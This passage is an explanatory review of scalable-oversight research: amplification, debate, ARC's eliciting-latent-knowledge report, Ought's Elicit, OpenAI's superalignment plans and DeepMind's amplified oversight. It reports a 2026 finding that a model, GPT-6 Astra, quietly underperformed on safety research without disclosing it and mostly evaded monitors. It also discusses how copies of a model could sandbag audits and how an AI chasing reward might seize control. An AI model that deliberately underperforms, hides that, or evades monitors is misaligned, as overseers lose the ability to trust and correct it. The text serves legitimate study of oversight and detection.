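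Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two AIs debate questions about a story that the AIs could read and the judge couldn't. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is reassuring because persuasive debaters might have fooled them.

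If people forecast better with an AI's help, that doesn't show they can judge the help. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six events. Some used an assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and others used one instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often such events usually happen. Both groups were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than people given a weaker model that made no forecasts. Excluding one unusual question, the improvement was 41 per cent with the first assistant and 29 per cent with the second. Because people improved so much even with an assistant designed to be worse, the improvement is weak evidence that they could tell its good advice from its bad.

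Models have also become better forecasters than the amateurs who are supposed to use them. On ForecastBench, the public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in about a year as more models overtook it. When the AI is the better forecaster, the council needs to check whether the person adds anything, which it can do by scoring the AI alone on the same questions.

The design depends on having experts who are right. It suits the soil survey, because an experienced tunnel engineer can say whether an assisted planner read it correctly. It suits the distant future much less. The specialists on borders were no better than generalists, so matching them would not show that an amateur had judged well. For the risk from AI, the council would have to choose whether to treat 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent as the correct answer.

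### Helpers that do worse without saying so

All of these tests assume that the copies work as hard on the real decision as they do in the test. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research than on matched work of another kind, and didn't disclose this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop.

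The overseer may be made up of copies of a model like this one. The copies could try their best when forecasting passenger numbers and road repairs, earn an excellent Brier score over several hundred questions, and then hold back when the planner asks them to look for faults in another AI's tunnel design. Consistency checks and reciprocal scoring would probably miss this, because copies of one model would tend to hold back in the same places. An amateur working with the model would have nothing to compare its answers with.

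OpenAI could measure the gap because it had matched tasks and a way of grading them. A council could do the same by planting faults chosen by an engineer in old proposals, then presenting half the proposals as routine budget reviews and half as audits of an AI's work. If the copies found 80 per cent of the faults in the budget reviews and 60 per cent in the audits, fifty proposals of each type would be barely enough to distinguish the difference from chance. The comparison covers only faults that people already know how to plant, and the copies may behave differently again if they recognise the proposals as a test.

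## How far researchers and laboratories have relied on the method since 2018

Much of the early support for iterated amplification came from closely connected people. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and, according to AXRP host Filan, sat on the board of Ought, which ran the first trials with people. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which a reader wrote to clear up their own confusion after many conversations with Christiano, calls his agenda "one of the most exciting and promising approaches to AI safety". By the end of 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Ought was building a product.

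### Christiano's search for failure stories

In a 2021 essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano explained why he had gone beyond amplification. He asks whether anyone can tell a plausible story in which a training method produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, rather than waiting for the method to fail in practice. If so, he changes the method or looks for another. He guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding one that survives this test.

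In his story about amplification, an AI learns to predict video by searching through a huge number of models of the physical world and keeping a good one. The search takes far more work than the AI can do while answering a question, and it produces more intermediate results than the AI can remember, so the overseer can't split it into questions for copies of the AI. People must either trust predictions they can't check or do without them and fall behind competitors. The story extends the argument about inaccessible information by giving a reason why amplification can't solve the problem.

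Rohin Shah asked in the comments what had changed Christiano's mind, since people had raised a similar case years earlier, doubting that helpers who each knew only one language could translate between two. Christiano replied that in 2016 he had hoped the learning could take place inside the tree of helpers. In mid-2017 he still found it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients", so he already considered the method incomplete when the OpenAI paper came out later that year.

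Christiano had paused his theoretical work to help get applied work going. He denied that he returned to theory because he had come to think the algorithms weren't ready. He said Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI, was probably never as worried about these failures as he was, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice, while Christiano was concerned with the worst case. The laboratories have mostly followed Irving's standard, and ARC followed Christiano's.

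### ARC and the diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by the camera footage the AI predicts. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can look perfect in that footage. The AI must in some sense know about the swap, because it predicted what the camera would show. ARC wanted to train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

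One possible approach was for AI assistants to teach people enough to understand more complicated plans. Amplification is one way to train such assistants. The three researchers assumed for the sake of argument that it worked as well as anyone could hope, and concluded that the approach still fell short. The assistants would extend human knowledge roughly as science does, by proposing ideas and testing them, whereas the AI acquires its knowledge through training. The two routes may not reach the same knowledge with a similar amount of computation. The researchers gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold. Similarly, an AI that can tell the planner why a soil pattern makes buildings sink may take far more computation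 than one that only predicts the sinking.

This counts as a failure because ARC wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training an AI without safeguards. A city might be willing to pay ten times as much for a planning AI that can explain itself, but ARC was worried about developers who would lose to their rivals if they spent that much more.

The three researchers concluded that better training data would not be enough, and that developers would need a way to favour an honest reporter over one that gives the answer a person would have reached. By the end of 2022, they hoped to have either made significant progress or learned why the problem is hard. ARC said in a later call for ideas, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that for every training strategy it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give plainly bad answers despite knowing better.

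ARC also limited itself to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. Solving its problem would let a planner ask whether buildings along the northern route will sink, or whether someone has tampered with the passenger counts. The planner would not directly learn whether residents will be better off with a tunnel than with bus lanes, since that depends partly on what counts as better. However, ARC argues in the report that honest answers to narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very capable AI.

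In December 2022 Christiano described a simple scheme in which one part of a model proposes plans and another part, trained on the same data, helps people evaluate them. Like the 2018 method, it gave human judges AI help, but it did not depend on an ever deeper tree of questions. He expected the scheme to work if no plan that people would reject on reflection could earn a high reward. His own research dealt with cases where the planning part relies on knowledge that the evaluating part doesn't use in its answers.

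### Ought's turn to Elicit

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Ought (2020) said that Elicit helped people build probability distributions, track how their beliefs changed and work together on forecasts, and that it would gradually automate more of their thinking. Elicit later became a research assistant. By the end of 2021 it had about 1,500 monthly users and was used mainly for reviewing scientific literature.

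Ought's stated reason for building Elicit is close to Christiano's reason for proposing amplification. Ought wrote that "outcomes are unavailable if we're reasoning about the long term", so developers should supervise the steps of the reasoning instead. It called a system *process-based* if people can understand how it divides a task and can supervise each step, and *outcome-based* if developers train the whole system on final results. It expected process-based systems to be more useful for long-range forecasting and policy, where nobody has results to train on, and less likely to game a measure of success. It also feared that developers would find it hard to switch once they had settled on outcome-based systems, and wanted to build process-based ones first.

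Ought's Elicit used decomposition without the training loop. Ought divided research into tasks such as searching, summarising and classifying, and language models carried out each one separately. Ought planned to improve the individual tasks with human feedback and with models that check answers. Elicit ran the tasks when a user needed them, so the steps can be inspected, but this doesn't by itself produce a stronger assistant, which was the purpose of distillation.

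Some people in the effective altruism community, which had supported Ought, couldn't see what Elicit had to do with AI alignment. A co-founder answered that it would show how to train powerful AI through decomposition. That seems reasonable for questions about published papers, where a user can check a summary against the paper. But the main difficulty in reviewing literature is the amount of reading, so success at it is weak evidence that the method can forecast outcomes ten years ahead. One reader doubted that process and outcome are easy to separate, because human brains seem to be mostly outcome-based and fairly inscrutable, yet people can still reason about the long term.

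### OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) still included amplification and debate in its strategy, but said that the company's work was mainly based on *recursive reward modelling*. In this method, people judge a model's work with help from other models, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. Models trained this way can then help people judge harder work.

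Like amplification, this method gives people AI help and builds up in stages. But it trains the model on a learned reward instead of having it imitate the overseer, so the model again gains by fooling the person or system that gives the reward. It also doesn't require anyone to split a question into subquestions, because an assistant can read the answer the person is judging and point out a flaw.

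OpenAI's best evidence for this approach came from a model it trained to write critical comments on summaries. People who read the comments found 50 per cent more flaws on average. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, wrote that this had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modelling, because helping people to evaluate was easier than he had thought. He noted that the task wasn't hard for people and that the model wasn't superhuman. The people could also see the text being summarised, so the result doesn't show that comments help when the relevant facts won't be known for ten years.

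The final stage of OpenAI's plan was to have AI do almost all the intellectual work of alignment research, while people mostly reviewed it. OpenAI thought this could work because "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. Under this plan, the method only had to produce an AI good enough to find the next method, whereas Christiano had wanted it to scale to any level of ability.

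OpenAI listed several limitations of its plan. AI help might amplify subtle biases in the assistant, as happens when every copy in an amplified overseer gives numbers more weight than descriptions. The weakest models able to help with alignment research might also already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. GPT-6 Astra's undisclosed poor work on some safety research is a mild case of this second problem.

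In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to carry out the plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, and aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The plan still included AI help for evaluators, under the name *scalable oversight*, but the announcement doesn't mention amplification. It adds a second line of research into how models extend what people have taught them to tasks that people can't supervise, which is close to what Christiano called transfer.

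The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and Quartz reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and would spread its work across other research groups. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Fortune (2024) listed further departures, including those of John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who had written the 2022 plan with Leike. Wu had also led the study of book summaries. The closure is better evidence of the company's priorities than of the method's value, since the team had used less than a quarter of its four years.

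### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses *amplified oversight* to mean any technique that uses AI to improve people's ability to supervise AI, including debate and AI critics. Despite the similar name, this is much broader than the 2018 method. The company's researchers preferred the term to "scalable oversight" because that phrase can also mean supervising a very large number of outputs.

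In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) made amplified oversight the first step in their plan for preventing misaligned AI. Developers would get good judgements with the AI's help, train the AI on them, and work out which situations need more oversight. The paper keeps Christiano's ideal of informed oversight, in which the overseer knows everything the AI knew when it produced an answer, but their plan aims for somewhat less.

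Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI by 2030 was plausible, so they concentrated on measures that developers could quickly add to existing training. More theoretical approaches might give stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. The team also assumed that AI abilities would not make large, sudden jumps as developers added computing power and research, which would let researchers test and fix each method as models improved. ARC had refused to rely on this kind of assumption.

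They also planned a second line of defence in case oversight fails. It treats the AI as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and restricted access to limit the harm it can do. This works best against acts that somebody can recognise as harmful when they happen. If a planning AI recommends a tunnel that slowly makes a city worse, there may be no such act for a monitor to catch.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested amplified oversight on fact-checking. An AI checker split each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers into separate claims, searched for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran the checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. The checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time. People working alone were right 75.1 per cent of the time, or 80.6 per cent by majority vote.

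On the 280 sentences the AI checker was least confident about, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the checker 60.5 per cent. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Also showing them the evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised it to 91.3 per cent. When people also saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on the AI too much. As they gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their judgements worse.

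Here decomposition is one step inside the AI checker, and people help only when the checker is unsure. This works only if the checker's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers could confirm that it was because they had careful human verdicts for every sentence, but the planner would have no such verdicts for year ten. If all 50 runs gave the same wrong forecast for the tunnel, the checker would be confident and no person would see the question.

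### Can people evaluate the work they hand over?

Amplification came up again in 2025, when researchers debated whether people could safely hand alignment research to AI. Yudkowsky had posed the problem with a hypothetical essay contest, in which Open Philanthropy asks what it is getting wrong about AI risk and its judges keep giving the prize to essays that reassure them. He asked how anyone could use those judgements to produce an AI with better views than the judges.

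The defender of handing over had offered amplification, in the form of the simulated researchers who each work for three months, only as an illustration. He expected developers to instead train an AI somewhat smarter than people on tasks whose answers are easy to check, then refine it on tasks that are hard to check. In the second stage, people would look at how the AI changes its mind when it gets new evidence. If it did so as reasonably as the most reasonable people, and wasn't secretly working against them, he would trust it to reason on its own for a long time. His critic asked why good performance on the checkable tasks should carry over to judging whether the next AI is safe.

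A planner could run the defender's test by giving the AI a new soil survey and checking whether its cost estimate changes as an experienced engineer's would. This is better than asking whether the AI's final verdict sounds right. But someone has to judge whether the change is reasonable, and the judges in Yudkowsky's contest might call any change reasonable if it made the AI's conclusion less worrying.

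In a related discussion that year, people disagreed about how common hard-to-evaluate work is. One essay argued that such work will hold back AI in many fields, including AI capabilities research, so companies will have strong reasons to solve the problem. A critic replied that it is the exception, since bad code doesn't run and a bad head of marketing eventually brings in no customers. The critic considered bridges and alignment different because failure there is far away and catastrophic.

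The critic imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising to press a reward button if it turned this into $1 billion. He would withdraw the money, wait a year, have lawyers and accountants look for crimes and tricks, and only then press the button. The essay he was criticizing had already argued that such rewards arrive slowly and provide little training data. He answered that people went to the Moon without first practising on Moon landings, and that an AI that can plan over long periods and wants the button pressed needs no practice either. He thought rewarding AI this way could automate most of the economy without people getting better at evaluating its work, until an AI seized control to get more reward.

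If he is right, commercial pressure won't produce the overseer a city needs. The reward button works for the billion dollars because the money is either in the account or not, and an investor who loses $100,000 can try again. The transit decision is more like his bridges. The city could promise to press the button in year ten, but it would still need to know whether its people were better off than they would have been with the other design.

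### Problems a computer can check

The Navier–Stokes result shows how useful a reliable check is. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent running for a century.

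Because a computer checked the proof, it doesn't matter how the agents divided the work, how many made mistakes or whether they all had the same bad habits. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments fool a judge who can read only a few of a thousand statements, but a computer can check every one. People still have to confirm that the computer verified the statement they wanted proved, but this is far less work than checking the proof, and many mathematicians can do it. Nobody can write the claim that a city will be better off with a tunnel in a form that a computer could verify, so 10,000 agents working on the transit decision would need an overseer at the end.

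Research on overseers that can judge what an unaided human cannot has mostly moved to methods other than iterated amplification. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists amplification among the proposed methods, but the earlier experiments it describes tested debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites amplification as background, then studies a person who questions a single model and accepts its answer only if it passes a series of checks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate, recursive reward modelling and models that score each step of an AI's reasoning, and finds too little evidence to rank them for AI agents in everyday use. Step-scoring models have done best in mathematics, where someone can label each step right or wrong, but open-ended work often has no such labels.

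No published research project from 2026 seems to use an amplified overseer to judge long-run outcomes. The closest methods are checklists that split a judgement into parts and forecasting systems that write their own subquestions. Researchers have mostly tested both in cases where the answer is known early.
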